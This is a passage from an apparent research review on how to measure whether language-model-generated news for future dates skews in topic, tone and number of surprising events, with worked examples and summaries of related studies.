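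AI's share of real news has probably risen since 2023, but recent counts of AI coverage do not show by how much. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a study by a media-monitoring company, analyses 6,006 articles about AI from 500 major outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. That is about two articles per outlet per month, so it is presumably a selection rather than a full count, and calculating a share would also require the number of articles on all subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports of AI-related harm into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention, some are losing it and others get it intermittently. Those trends are in shares of AI coverage, which could all stay the same while AI's share of the news doubled.

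CARMA's special topics include military uses of AI, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives. A classifier that gives each article one subject might label these defence, society and business. AI's share of the news could then grow a great deal without changing the share of technology news. To measure AI's share, a researcher needs a separate yes-or-no label for whether a story is substantially about AI.

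For the rest of the measurement, the researcher takes the same outlets every month, removes pages that aren't news, draws a random sample of articles and applies the AI label. The outlets stay fixed because adding a technology site halfway through would look like growing interest in AI. Leaving in shop pages and property listings would enlarge the total and make every real subject's share look smaller.

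### A reference for a date that has not arrived

A researcher can compare generated news with what newspapers published only for months that have already passed. For a future month such as March 2029, any reference consists of past news and an assumption about how much the news will change.

The simplest assumption is that future news will resemble the most recent months of real news. Dai and colleagues found some support for this over short periods. They counted on how many of the previous 100 days each word had appeared in an article title, then checked whether it appeared the next day. The probability rose roughly linearly with the count (R² = 0.843), much as earlier research had found for New York Times headlines. But the fit is to average probabilities, so individual words are less predictable than the R² suggests. It also covers only the next day, and a storyline that fills the papers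 for 100 days may have vanished three years later.

A full year of news is a better reference corpus than a few months, because it includes every season. But it can still miss events that happen less than once a year. News for November 2028 should include an American presidential election, for example, and the 12 months up to October 2026 contain none. November 2024 might be a better guide to the amount of election coverage, although it is older.

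Extending a trend allows for change, but it works only if the trend continues. In the headline data, the share of headlines expressing joy rose from 2000 to 2010 and then fell until 2019, so a forecast made in 2010 from the previous decade would have gotten the direction wrong. The same method would have gotten the direction of overall sentiment right but underestimated the decline. Fast growth is even harder to extend. If AI's share had been 2% in 2023 and doubled every year, it would reach 128% in 2029. Doubling the odds (AI's share divided by the share of everything else) keeps the result below 100% but still gives 57%, which is hard to believe for a general newspaper.

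A third approach is to compare against several past years and call a topic skewed only if its share falls outside the range seen in those years. This makes one unusual year less likely to decide the result. It works well for topics whose share fluctuates around a steady level, but badly for growing topics, because their true future share may lie outside the range. A wide range also lets inaccurate generators pass. If health news made up 5% of newspaper coverage in most years and 25% during a pandemic, a generator that gave it 20% every month would pass.

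The choice of assumption can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a generator gives 12% of its stories for March 2029 to AI. That is too much compared with an 8% share in the latest real year, but too little if a moderate trend leads to 15%. Sport might be much easier to judge. If its share of the same papers had stayed between 9% and 11% for ten years, a generator that gave it 2% would be giving it too little coverage under all three assumptions.

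The latest full year is therefore a sensible main reference, and earlier years can be added to show normal variation. For any subject with a strong trend, the researcher can repeat the comparison with several assumed shares of coverage. If the skew changes sign across those assumptions, the researcher should report its direction as unknown.

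## Do models write too much about technology and too little local news?

No published study appears to have counted the topics in future-dated news that a model wrote with a free choice of subject. The collections from *Time-R1*, *NeoQA* and Zheng and colleagues don't show what models would choose, because their designers fixed much of the topic mix in advance. The only evidence is indirect, and comes from a small study of generated headlines without future dates, two experiments on what models write about when given no subject, and chatbots' descriptions of the year 2050. These sources make some topic skew likely, but they don't show that every generator leans towards technology, and they contain very little about local news.

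### Headlines without names

Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025), in *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, come closest to counting topics. They had Meta's Llama 3 write 510 negative headlines for work on sentiment classifiers. In the first stage, the model chose its own subjects and wrote about 150 headlines in 28 categories. In the second, it wrote headlines in 35 categories that the researchers chose, ranging from politics and crime to gardening and comics.

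The first stage does not clearly show which subjects Llama 3 prefers. Babalola and colleagues mention a lean towards some categories but give no shares, and their follow-up prompts would have obscured it. They asked for diverse areas of life, then for international headlines, then for subjects that the model had not yet covered. Of the 58 categories in the final dataset, 23 were not on the researchers' list, so they presumably came from the model. Ten of those 23 are world regions, such as Africa and Oceania, or global subjects, such as "Global Health". The request for international headlines could account for these ten, so they are not good evidence that the model prefers world news to local news.

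The final counts are no more useful, because they reflect what the researchers requested. Every category has 5, 10 or 15 headlines. Technology has 15 (2.9% of the total), the same number as business, sport, health, education and politics.

The ten headlines in the "Local" category included only six different ones, while the ten on gardening and the ten obituaries had no repeats. But "News" and "Government" had only three different headlines each, so the repetition may come from vague labels rather than from local news itself. Gardening is an obvious subject for a headline, but a local headline needs a place, and the published prompts don't name any.

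The clearest difference between the synthetic and real headlines was in proper nouns, the names of particular people, places and organisations. Babalola and colleagues took 66 current headlines from the aggregator NewsNow and removed punctuation and common words such as "the" from both sets. Proper nouns made up 15.4% of the remaining words in the real headlines but only 0.5% in the synthetic ones. The 66 real headlines had 80 proper nouns and the 510 synthetic ones had 13, so at least 497 of the synthetic headlines had none. The synthetic headlines also contained no numbers, while the real ones had 15.

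The small sample is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but there are other possible reasons. The real headlines were general news, not negative news, and some were much longer. The sample prompt also asked for an average of eight words per headline and for "general negativity (not specific to any group or segment of society)". A model that followed this instruction would have had good reason to leave names out. Babalola and colleagues also suggest that putting a real name in an invented negative story would be unacceptable. Repeating the study with neutral news and permission to invent people and towns would show how much of the gap remains.

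They also compared the synthetic headlines with a larger set of 10,821 real ones, but that set can't serve as a baseline for topics. Its makers collected roughly 100 headlines for each of more than 100 categories, so it has almost as many about bodybuilding (94) as about elections (99).

Even if the shortage of names is real, it doesn't establish a shortage of local news, because names are a poor guide to whether a story is local. "County delays flood barrier vote after second contractor withdraws" is local but contains no proper noun, while a headline about a president's visit to Beijing contains at least one and isn't local. The study therefore supports the complaint that generated headlines lack particulars, but it is weak evidence about how many of them are local.

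### Subjects that models choose for themselves

Another way to look for topic preferences is to give a model a prompt that suggests no subject. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, did this with 16 models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers wrote 36 short openings, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Some were only punctuation. Each model continued randomly chosen openings 16,000 times, for 256,000 texts across all models, each up to 4,096 tokens long. Another language model then assigned each text to a category.

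The researchers left out the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply. With the template, models often replied to such an opening with a question about what the user wanted, whereas without it they continued the text.

The model families wrote about very different subjects. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) together made up more than half of the GPT-OSS texts, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Llama had the least technical content of the four. Its most common category was literature (9.1%), and it also wrote about psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religion was the subject of 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts but fewer than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions.

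The labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, which belongs to one of the families under study. But Kwon and Zou repeated the labelling with other models and found that the main results held.

These differences are evidence against a universal technology bias. The same news prompt might produce quite different skews in GPT-OSS and Llama, so neither result could be assumed to apply to models in general. But mathematics and programming were among the five most common categories in every family. Kwon and Zou suggest that training data may contain a lot of both because developers care about them for benchmarks and applications. All four families may therefore share a technical lean, although its strength varies a great deal.

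Writing about programming is very different from writing technology news. When DeepSeek wrote about programming, its most common subject was Fortran, a language from the 1950s. GPT-OSS more often wrote about algorithm puzzles, and one of its texts is an attempt at a problem that appears to come from the USA Computing Olympiad. A model that writes about such puzzles unprompted could still write a sensible front page when asked for one.

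In Kwon and Zou's study, GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any model family, but it doesn't necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. They explain that an explicit task strongly guides what a model writes, while after a neutral opening it falls back on its default distribution. "Write ten headlines for 14 March 2029" is an explicit task, so the default distribution might matter much less for it.

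The most natural explanation for these preferences is how often each topic appears in the training data. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues generally that training rewards a model for predicting common continuations, so topics that were frequent in the training text will tend to be frequent in what the model writes. The paper does not test this by measuring topics. In its simplest form, the argument also doesn't predict a skew in news, because a model that had learned the topic mix of news perfectly would reproduce it. A skew would appear only if the news in the training data differed from the reference corpus or if other kinds of text influenced the model's news.

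Both skews are plausible. *Temporally Varied News Headline Generation with GPT 3* notes that the web contains far more text from recent years than from earlier ones. Since AI's share of real coverage has probably risen since 2023, a model trained mostly on recent text might write about AI at the current rate in every year it covers. Models could write too little local news if small newspapers are rare in the training data, or if their articles appear only behind paywalls.

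Testing this explanation requires a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2. A researcher could classify a sample of the news articles in that data and compare their topics with those of the news the base model writes. A match would support the explanation without proving it, because the model might have learned the same mix from something else. A stronger test would continue training two copies of a small model on news collections that differ only in their share of technology stories, such as 5% in one and 25% in the other. If the copies then wrote very different amounts of technology news, the training data would be the cause of the difference.

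### Fewer subjects after post-training

Post-training could also change the topic mix, even if the base model's mix were accurate. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model at a temperature of 1. In all eight domains, the instruction-tuned model repeated its most common choice more often than the base model did and made fewer different choices.

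A further experiment suggests that the subject of this model's answer is set before the first word. The researchers gave it the open request about food but made its answer begin with "Haggis is". Its uncertainty about the words that followed was higher than when the request itself was about haggis, as one would expect if the opening conflicted with a subject that was already set. The base model showed the reverse pattern, probably because the opening narrowed down what could come next.

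If news generation works the same way, a model would pick each headline's subject from a short list, and 200 requests would keep returning the same few subjects. But neither the experiment nor the letter and number tests of Jang and colleagues can show which news topics a model would produce most often. That depends on which subjects were most likely before post-training, and on which ones the people or programs judging the model's answers rated highest.

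Local news might be especially vulnerable to concentration because it consists of so many different stories. Suppose that a base model would give 20% of its output to technology and 20% to local news. The technology share comes from two stock stories with a probability of 10% each, one about AI regulation and one about chip makers' shares. The local share comes from 20 stories with a probability of 1% each, such as a school closure in one town and a new bus route in another. If post-training squared the probability of every story and then rescaled them all to add up to 100%, the two subjects would end up in the ratio

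(2 × 0.10²) : (20 × 0.01²) = 0.020 : 0.002 = 10 : 1.

Technology would then get ten times as much coverage as local news, although the two started with equal shares and nothing in the process favoured technology. The figures are invented, and real post-training doesn't follow a rule this simple. The result also depends on the order of the choices. If the model picks "a local story" before it picks a town, local news could keep its 20% share while the same town and the same school closure recur. The repeated "Local" headlines from Llama 3 would fit this possibility, but ten headlines are far too few to establish it.

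Giving the same news prompt to a base model and to its versions after each stage of post-training would test this explanation. For a fair comparison, the prompt should be the top of a newspaper page, which every version can continue. The post-trained versions are also worth running with and without the chat template, because they might produce a wider range of news when they continue a page than when they answer a request. G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B was almost certain of each next token in its own chat answers but far less certain when it read ordinary web text without the template. Its median entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, was 0.02 nats in the chat answers and 1.74 nats on the web text, though part of this gap comes from the difference between the texts.

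### What a future date might call up

The third explanation is the date itself. Training data can't include real news from years after it was collected, so whatever it contains about 2040 must be forecasts, government plans, company announcements, advertisements for distant products, or fiction. A request for news from 2040 might therefore lead a model towards that kind of writing, which features a lot of technology and little local government. No study appears to have tested this hypothesis on news.

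Some chatbot descriptions of the future are consistent with the claim that models write too much about technology. For the master's thesis *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (University of Turku), Lantta (2025) collected 108 descriptions from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on a single day in January 2025. The prompts asked for possible, probable and preferable futures in equal numbers. Technology appeared in "practically all the components" of the results. Transhumanism, the idea of improving human beings through technology, appeared in 67 descriptions (62%), and its most frequent keyword was space colonisation. A concern for ethical or human-centred technology appeared in 87 (81%). The word "religion" occurred only three times in the collection.

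The thesis is about religion and related beliefs, so Lantta did not measure what share of the text concerned technology. The prompts also asked for a description of the future, which encourages chatbots to describe large changes, whereas a newspaper reports what happened yesterday. There were no descriptions of 1990 or 2025 for comparison, so the future date may not explain the focus on technology. The same chatbots might also have started with smartphones and AI if asked to describe life in 2025.

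This explanation is also hard to separate from concentration, the tendency of models to return to the same few ideas whatever the year. Lantta had planned to start a fresh conversation for every description in the collection, but the results were too similar. In the final procedure, Lantta asked for one future and then, in the same conversation, for three more that were different. Concentration could therefore explain part of the uniform emphasis on technology.

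If the models learned this emphasis from human writing about the future, that writing should also be full of technology. *How digital will the future be?* (Bugeau, 2023) examined 35 scenarios from 14 studies of how society might adapt to climate change. Digital technology was present in all of them, but it would be present in any accurate description of today too. Bugeau also found that such studies rarely focus on the role of digital technology, and that none of the general ones foresee a breakthrough beyond the technologies already in use. Forecasts like these are unlikely to make a model write too much about technology. Science fiction might, but only if the model treats a front page with a future date as a cue to write fiction, and such a page looks much more like the millions of real front pages in its training data.

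A date alone may also be a fairly weak cue. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, naming a different year rarely changed a model's verb tenses, and it might change the topics just as rarely. If so, news for 2029 would look much like news for the last year in the training data, and a prompt that used the word "future" would change the topics more than one that gave only a date.

### The same prompt with three dates

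A direct test would use one prompt and change only the date. A researcher could ask for the main headlines of a regional daily newspaper on Wednesday 14 March 2018, Wednesday 12 March 2025 and Wednesday 14 March 2029, using a generator whose training data covers the first two. These dates share a weekday and a season because newspapers publish different things at weekends and in summer. Using several dozen dates from each year would reduce the influence of any single event. For example, Stephen Hawking died on 14 March 2018, and a model that had learned this would generate an unusual amount of science news for that date.

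For 2018 and 2025, the researcher can subtract each topic's share of real headlines from its share of generated headlines. Suppose that technology made up 6% of comparable newspapers' real headlines in 2018 and 9% in 2025, but 12% and 15% of the generated headlines (all invented figures). The generated share would be six percentage points too high in both years. If the real trend continued and the excess stayed the same, technology would make up about 17% of the headlines generated for 2029. A share close to that would not suggest that future dates have an effect of their own, but a share of 30% would need another explanation.

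A jump in technology headlines for 2029 could have a cause other than science fiction. For dates in 2018 and 2025, the generator can draw on real news in its training data, which pulls its topics towards the real mix. It has no such news for 2029, so it falls back on its default topics. If those are heavy on technology, the share will jump even if the date doesn't prompt the model to write fiction. A version of the prompt with no date helps to separate the two explanations. If the undated headlines contain as much technology as those for 2029, the likely cause is the lack of real news to draw on. If the 2029 headlines contain clearly more, the future date itself is increasing the share.

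The researcher could add a version that keeps the 2029 date and also describes the newspaper as coming from the future. If the jump appeared only in this version, leaving out the word "future" might be enough to prevent it.

Researchers can compare all three explanations by running every version on both a base model and its post-trained counterpart. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation were the only cause.

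| Explanation | Base model, past dates | Post-trained model, past dates | Either model, future dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic frequencies in the training data | Skewed | About equally skewed | No jump beyond the real trend and the undated prompt |
| Concentration by post-training | Close to the real mix | Fewer topics, with larger shares for the favourites | No jump beyond the real trend and the undated prompt |
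| Future dates call up forecasts and fiction | Close to the real mix | Close to the real mix | More technology than the trend or the undated prompt would predict |

The causes could also work together. A future date might make stories about robots slightly more likely, and post-training might then amplify that tendency until they dominate. In that case, the share of robot stories would rise slightly between 2025 and 2029 in the base model's output and much more in the post-trained model's.

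The format of the request needs as much care as the date. If the prompt asks for ten headlines at once, the model may write one for each section of a newspaper, which would put technology and local news at about 10% each for every year and hide any effect of the date. Asking for a single headline in each of several hundred separate calls makes this less likely, but gives more weight to the topics the model produces most readily. The test should therefore use the same format as the evaluation, since a generator could skew toward technology in only one format.

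## Is the tone of generated news too positive?

In the closest comparison, news written by models from 2023 was slightly less negative than real news, with less fear and disgust but more sadness. Other studies found a much stronger positive lean in film plots and simulated conversations, but neither is a good proxy for news.

### One headline, two versions of the story

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, collected 13,371 New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024. They gave each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph to six base models (Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and four sizes of Meta's first LLaMa family), which continued the text for up to 200 tokens. The prompts included no date, but every article appeared after the models' release, so the continuations are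 close to synthetic future news, except that a journalist had already chosen the subject.

A classifier then gave each human and model text one of seven labels.

| Label | Human texts | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2% | 53.7–56.6% |
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 8.8–9.7% |
| Joy | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Anger | 8.0% | 6.1–7.7% |
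| Surprise | 2.9% | 2.7–3.5% |

Fear, disgust, sadness and anger together made up 36.7% of the human texts and between 32.2% and 33.8% of each model's. The models therefore produced about three to five fewer negative texts per 100, a modest difference. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues describe the amount of anger as roughly equal, although all six models produced less of it than the human writers did.

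They did not test the emotion results for statistical significance. With about 13,000 texts on each side, the standard error of the difference between two shares near 10% is about 0.4 percentage points. The gap in fear, 1.5 to 2.4 points, is about four to six times that error, while Falcon's excess of joy, 0.2 points, is about half of it.

The headline largely fixed the topic, so differences in subject can explain little of the gap. Preference tuning can't explain it, because none of these models had been through it. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that base models blur the differences between styles of writing, and that Meta may have filtered toxic text out of LLaMa's training data. A simpler possible explanation is that the journalist knew what had happened, while the model had only the headline to work from, and a vaguer article may contain fewer frightening details. The researchers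 accept that a person writing from the headline alone would have had the same problem.

Text length may matter too. The models wrote 11% to 52% more sentences than the journalists, and a classifier that gives one label to a whole text might label longer texts differently.

These percentages are a historical baseline. A generator in 2026 will usually be a much more capable, post-trained model, and post-training could have made its tone more positive or more negative. Repeating the experiment with a current base model and its post-trained version, on headlines from after both models' training cutoffs, would show how far the old result still holds.

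Newer work is compatible with flat emotion in generated news but doesn't show whether that news is too cheerful. *DSIPA* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for model-written text. GPT-4 rewrites a passage in a neutral tone, and the detector measures how much the passage's sentiment profile changes. Model-written text tends to change less than human text. The method worked on several kinds of writing, including news, and on several models, including GPT-5.2. However, text with steady sentiment could still be negative, and a passage might also change little because it already resembled GPT-4's own style.

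### Happy endings and agreeable conversations

Film plots show a much larger difference. Tian, Huang and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, 2024) took 819 synopses of recent films from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write its own synopsis for each film from a disguised title, the opening situation and the genre. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then classified 440 synopses by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

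Nearly a quarter of the human plots had one of two unhappy shapes, compared with 3% of GPT-4's. The plot was a steady fall in 14.6% of the human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and a fall, a recovery and a second fall in 9.3% and 1.7%. A steady rise was about three times as common in GPT-4's plots (13.0%) as in the human ones (4.4%). The gap in mood was also wider in the second half of the stories. GPT-4 tended to introduce the major setback early and resolve it quickly.

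This result, also from an older model, comes from a genre in which stories have to end. Newspapers often report the middle of a story, such as the second day of a strike. The tendency to resolve trouble might therefore matter most when a generator extends one story over many events, as in *NeoQA*, where a scandal about a restaurant's suppliers led to a certification scheme for local vendors. It could still affect a single headline if the generator wrote "County approves flood barrier after year of delays" instead of reporting the latest delay.

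Conversations simulated by language models also skew positive. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) gave social roles to copies of eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families and had them chat in groups. They used VADER, a tool that rates sentiment from a list of emotionally charged words, to score about 179,000 of the resulting messages and about 320,000 messages between people. The models' messages were more positive overall than people's and used fewer words of disagreement and negation. In a test with one small Llama model, conversations became more positive as groups grew beyond five members.

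OpenAI's o3 was a partial exception, because its messages did not differ significantly in sentiment from one of the two human collections. Both o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which are trained to reason before they answer, were less positive than the other six models. If this pattern carries over to news, switching to a reasoning model could make the tone less positive even with the same prompt.

It is uncertain whether the positive tone of generated chats carries over to generated news, because people chatting have reasons to be polite that a reporter covering a bankruptcy does not. Chatting back and forth may also amplify the effect, since each cheerful message becomes part of the prompt for the next.

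Bian and colleagues looked for a cause of the positive tone in two large public collections of preference judgments. In both, the preferred answers were more positive on average than the rejected ones. Training on such judgments could make a model's writing more positive, but the researchers present the link as a correlation. They did not test it by training one model on these judgments and another on a set with balanced sentiment. Preference tuning also can't be the only source of positive tone, because base models, which have had no preference tuning, already produced text with less fear and disgust when continuing New York Times headlines.

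### Grim news on request

Language models can write grim news. *FakeGPT* (Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which partly concerns ways around ChatGPT's refusals, includes a simulated report of explosions across New York that killed at least 50 people. But the user had already named an attack on the city, so ChatGPT supplied only the details. The example is weak evidence against a positive skew, because it shows only that the 2023 model could write a grim story, and not whether it would write one when asked for an ordinary day's news.

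Generated news may have the wrong mix of tones without being too positive on average. A generator could write plenty of catastrophes and plenty of good news but leave out the mildly bad stories that fill real newspapers, such as a delayed vote, a retailer that misses its sales forecast, or a bus route that loses its evening service. Its average tone might still match that of real news. In the invented example below, both collections have a mean of −0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1.

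| Kind of story | Tone score | Real stories per 100 | Generated stories per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | −0.9 | 10 | 25 |
| Mildly bad | −0.3 | 40 | 5 |
| Neutral | 0 | 30 | 44 |
| Good | +0.5 | 20 | 26 |

This missing middle is a hypothesis, and none of the experiments above tests it. The emotion labels don't separate mild from severe sadness. The film study measures the shape of a plot, so losing a job and losing a family could produce the same arc. A test would need to score severity on several levels and compare the whole distribution, not only the mean.

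Whether the news skews negative or positive matters when testing whether models behave differently at later dates. A page with five catastrophes where a real paper has two may signal an emergency to the model under test, while a uniformly cheerful page may look like advertising.

### Reluctance to predict bad events

A model might also avoid bad news because it has learned not to speculate about it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, write that language models typically avoid predictions on sensitive or potentially harmful subjects, including elections, market prices, legal outcomes and disasters. To get GPT-4's prediction of when there would be a colony on Mars, for example, they asked indirectly. They supplied a year for an earlier step, a Moon colony, and used each answer to set the year in the next question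 until the answers settled into a stable range.

If a generator applies this caution when asked for news from 2029, it may leave out convictions, crashes and earthquakes. Product launches, festivals and new parks would then make up more of the news, and the tone would be more positive. This is an inference, since Zhu and Griffiths did not measure tone.

They also list one kind of very good news that models avoided predicting, technological breakthroughs such as a cure for cancer. Caution might therefore remove both very good and very bad news, leaving a page that is bland rather than cheerful. It might also change how a story is told. For example, "Jury begins deliberations in fraud trial" is a safer prediction than "Former minister guilty of fraud" because it claims less, and its tone is neutral.

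There are two more reasons for doubt. A model may treat a request for an invented front page differently from a request for a forecast. The observation is also from 2024, and newer models, such as GPT-5.1, have answered forecasting questions in experiments, including the one on simulated ignorance, so the reluctance may have weakened.

If a model's news is too positive because the model avoids harmful claims about real people, it should produce more scandals, defeats and convictions when the people are fictional. Comparing news generated about real public figures with news about invented ones would test this. If both were equally positive, caution about real people would not be the cause, although a broader reluctance to predict disasters could be.

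### How much of the gap comes from topics?

A generated collection can be more cheerful than real news even if every story has the right tone for its subject. If newspapers write gloomily about war and crime and more brightly about technology, a generator that produces too many technology stories will be more positive on average. Telling it to sound more serious would change the tone of its stories, when the problem is the mix of topics.

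Scoring the tone of each topic separately makes it possible to split the gap. For each topic, let *p* be its share of real news and *q* its share of synthetic news, and let *s* and *t* be the mean tones of its real and synthetic stories. Then

overall gap = Σ*qt* − Σ*ps* = Σ(*q* − *p*)*s* + Σ*q*(*t* − *s*).

The first sum on the right is the part that comes from the topic mix, with tone held at its real values and only the topic shares changed. The second is the part that comes from tone within topics. Here is an invented example with two topics, where "hard news" means subjects such as politics, crime and war.

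| Topic | Real share *p* | Synthetic share *q* | Real tone *s* | Synthetic tone *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard news | 60% | 30% | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Technology | 40% | 70% | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The mean tone of the real news is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.1 = −0.20. The mean for the synthetic news is 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.7 × 0.3 = +0.12, so the gap is 0.32. It splits as follows:

- Topic mix: (0.3 − 0.6) × (−0.4) + (0.7 − 0.4) × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15
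- Tone within topics: 0.3 × (−0.3 + 0.4) + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17

With the tone of each topic held at its real-news value, correcting the generator's topic mix removes 0.15 of the gap, or nearly half. With the synthetic tones unchanged, the same correction lowers the mean from +0.12 to 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.06, a fall of 0.18. The results differ because topic mix and tone interact. The second calculation attributes 0.18 of the gap to topic and 0.14 to tone, so a researcher should state which order the calculation uses.

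The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. Suppose real technology news is half lawsuits and outages, with a tone of −0.3, and half product launches, with a tone of +0.5, which gives the average of +0.1 in the table. A generator that matched the real tone of both kinds, but made 75% of its technology stories launches, would average +0.3. The 0.14 that the calculation assigned to tone within technology would then be a difference in topic, and only the 0.03 from hard news would remain as a difference in tone. But if the categories are very fine, some will contain too few stories for a reliable mean.

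In the New York Times experiment, each generated text had the same headline as a real one, so *q* was close to *p* and the first sum was close to zero. The small gap in emotion therefore comes mostly from differences within topics. When a generator picks its own subjects, its choice of topics also affects the total gap and could make it larger or smaller. Writing more about technology raises the average tone only if real technology stories are more positive than the stories they replace. If coverage of AI in 2029 is mostly about job losses and security breaches, a generator that writes too much about AI could be too negative.

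### How the scoring method changes the result

All of these calculations need a tone score for every text, and the score depends on how the researcher obtains it. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, judge the sentiment of 213 real news headlines. The models answered as simulated survey respondents, and the researchers varied the answer format.

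| Form of the answer | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counted as positive | 39.9% |
| One of two arbitrary letters, with their meanings swapped in half of the trials | 24.6% |
| Yes or no to whether the headline is positive | 23.2% |
| Yes or no to whether the headline is negative | 59.3% |

The headlines were the same each time, so the difference of 36 percentage points between the last two rows came from the question. The models tended to answer "no", which counted as a negative judgment in one case and a positive one in the other. Ratings from 1 to 6 agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of at least 0.62 for every model and no significant bias overall. Answers given as arbitrary letters were too negative.

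Real and generated headlines therefore need to be classified with the same question. Some error may remain even then, because the form of the question probably matters most for headlines that are hard to classify, and one collection may have more of those.

The measured skew can depend on the question put to the judge. Suppose that 20% of real headlines are clearly positive, 30% are clearly negative and 50% are borderline, while the figures for generated headlines are 45%, 45% and 10%. If the judge calls 60% of borderline headlines positive, the positive totals are almost equal, at 50% for real news and 51% for generated news. If a different question lowers that 60% to 20%, the totals become 30% and 47%, a skew of 17 points, even though the researcher treated both collections identically. Comparisons would be especially prone to this error when the generator writes few borderline stories.

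Emotion classifiers, which Rozado and colleagues found unreliable on single headlines, make a different kind of mistake that can make the gap between two collections look smaller than it is. If a classifier detects fear in 60% of the texts that express it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others, the measured gap is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 times the true gap. The measured gap for fear in the New York Times experiment averaged about two percentage points, which would then correspond to a true gap of about 3.6 points.

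That correction assumes the classifier has equal error rates on human and model text. If it detected fear in 60% of the fearful human texts but only 45% of the fearful model texts, perhaps because models express fear in less familiar ways, two collections with the same true share of fear could score 10.8% and 9.2%. That difference would be enough to explain the gap between journalists and the largest LLaMa model.

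People would have to label some texts of both kinds to find out which case applies. Fear is rare, so about 1,000 texts of each kind would contain only about 100 fearful ones, enough to estimate the detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Annotators in the headline study agreed far more often on positive or negative sentiment than on emotions, so sentiment is a safer first measure of tone.

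## Do generated futures contain too few surprises?

Nobody appears to have counted the surprising events in news that a model wrote for future dates. A simple probability argument suggests that some generators would report too few. Several large studies show that models repeat themselves, but this is a different problem, because a collection can be repetitive without being predictable.

### Four meanings of novelty

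| Meaning | High when | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | The wording is unusual | A language model's probabilities for the text |
| Variety | The stories differ from one another | The rest of the collection |
| Event surprise | The event was improbable beforehand | What people knew before it happened |
| Persistence | A new person or storyline appears and stays in the news | Earlier and later coverage |

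The invented headline "Drizzle keeps its annual appointment with the county fair" has high surprisal because its wording is unusual, but low event surprise because rain at a fair is ordinary. "Prime minister resigns" could have low surprisal and high event surprise, if the prime minister seemed secure the day before.

If a model gives a headline a probability of one in a million, the headline has a surprisal of about 20 bits (−log₂(0.000001) ≈ 20). Part of that may reflect the event, because a model that gives a high probability to the prime minister staying will give "resigns" a lower one. But surprisal also depends on every choice of word, so two reports of the same resignation can have very different scores.

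Varied wording doesn't guarantee varied stories either. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in model output, treats word-level surprise separately from the repetition of ideas, and cites evidence that models' stories can differ in their words while reusing the same plot elements. Similarly, two hundred generated headlines could all be worded differently and still all be about delayed building projects.

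A set of reports can also be varied without containing surprising events, for example if it covers two hundred different scheduled meetings. The reverse can happen if all two hundred reports cover one unexpected assassination.

### What happens when a generator picks the likeliest outcome

If 100 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening in a given month, such as a particular minister resigning or a particular company going bankrupt, five of them happen on average. Between two and nine happen in about 93% of months, and none happen in about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). A generator that always picks the more likely outcome reports none of them every month, even though each of its 100 predictions is the best available.

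No generator can predict which five events will happen, but one with a 5% chance of reporting each of the 100 events would match their rate on average. Most of its surprises would be wrong, since an average of only 0.25 per month (100 × 0.05 × 0.05) would coincide with a real one. It would get about 90.5 of the 100 outcomes right, while a generator that never reports a surprise would get 95. A researcher who chose a generator for its forecasting accuracy would therefore prefer the one that never reports a surprise.

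The coin-flip analysis in *Heads or Tails* (2025) separates two ways for a model to get the rate of heads wrong. If a program always takes the most probable token, a model that favours "Heads" even slightly produces it every time. If the program draws at random between the two most likely tokens, the rate can still be wrong because the model's probabilities are wrong.

Actual generators probably include some surprises, but fewer than really occur. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a fair coin flip 200 times, it returned heads in 85% of calls, so tails became rarer without disappearing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of two competing tokens and rescales them to add up to 100%. If a generator did the same to the probabilities of "happens" and "doesn't happen", a 5% chance would become about 0.3%, and 76% of months would contain none of the 100 events.

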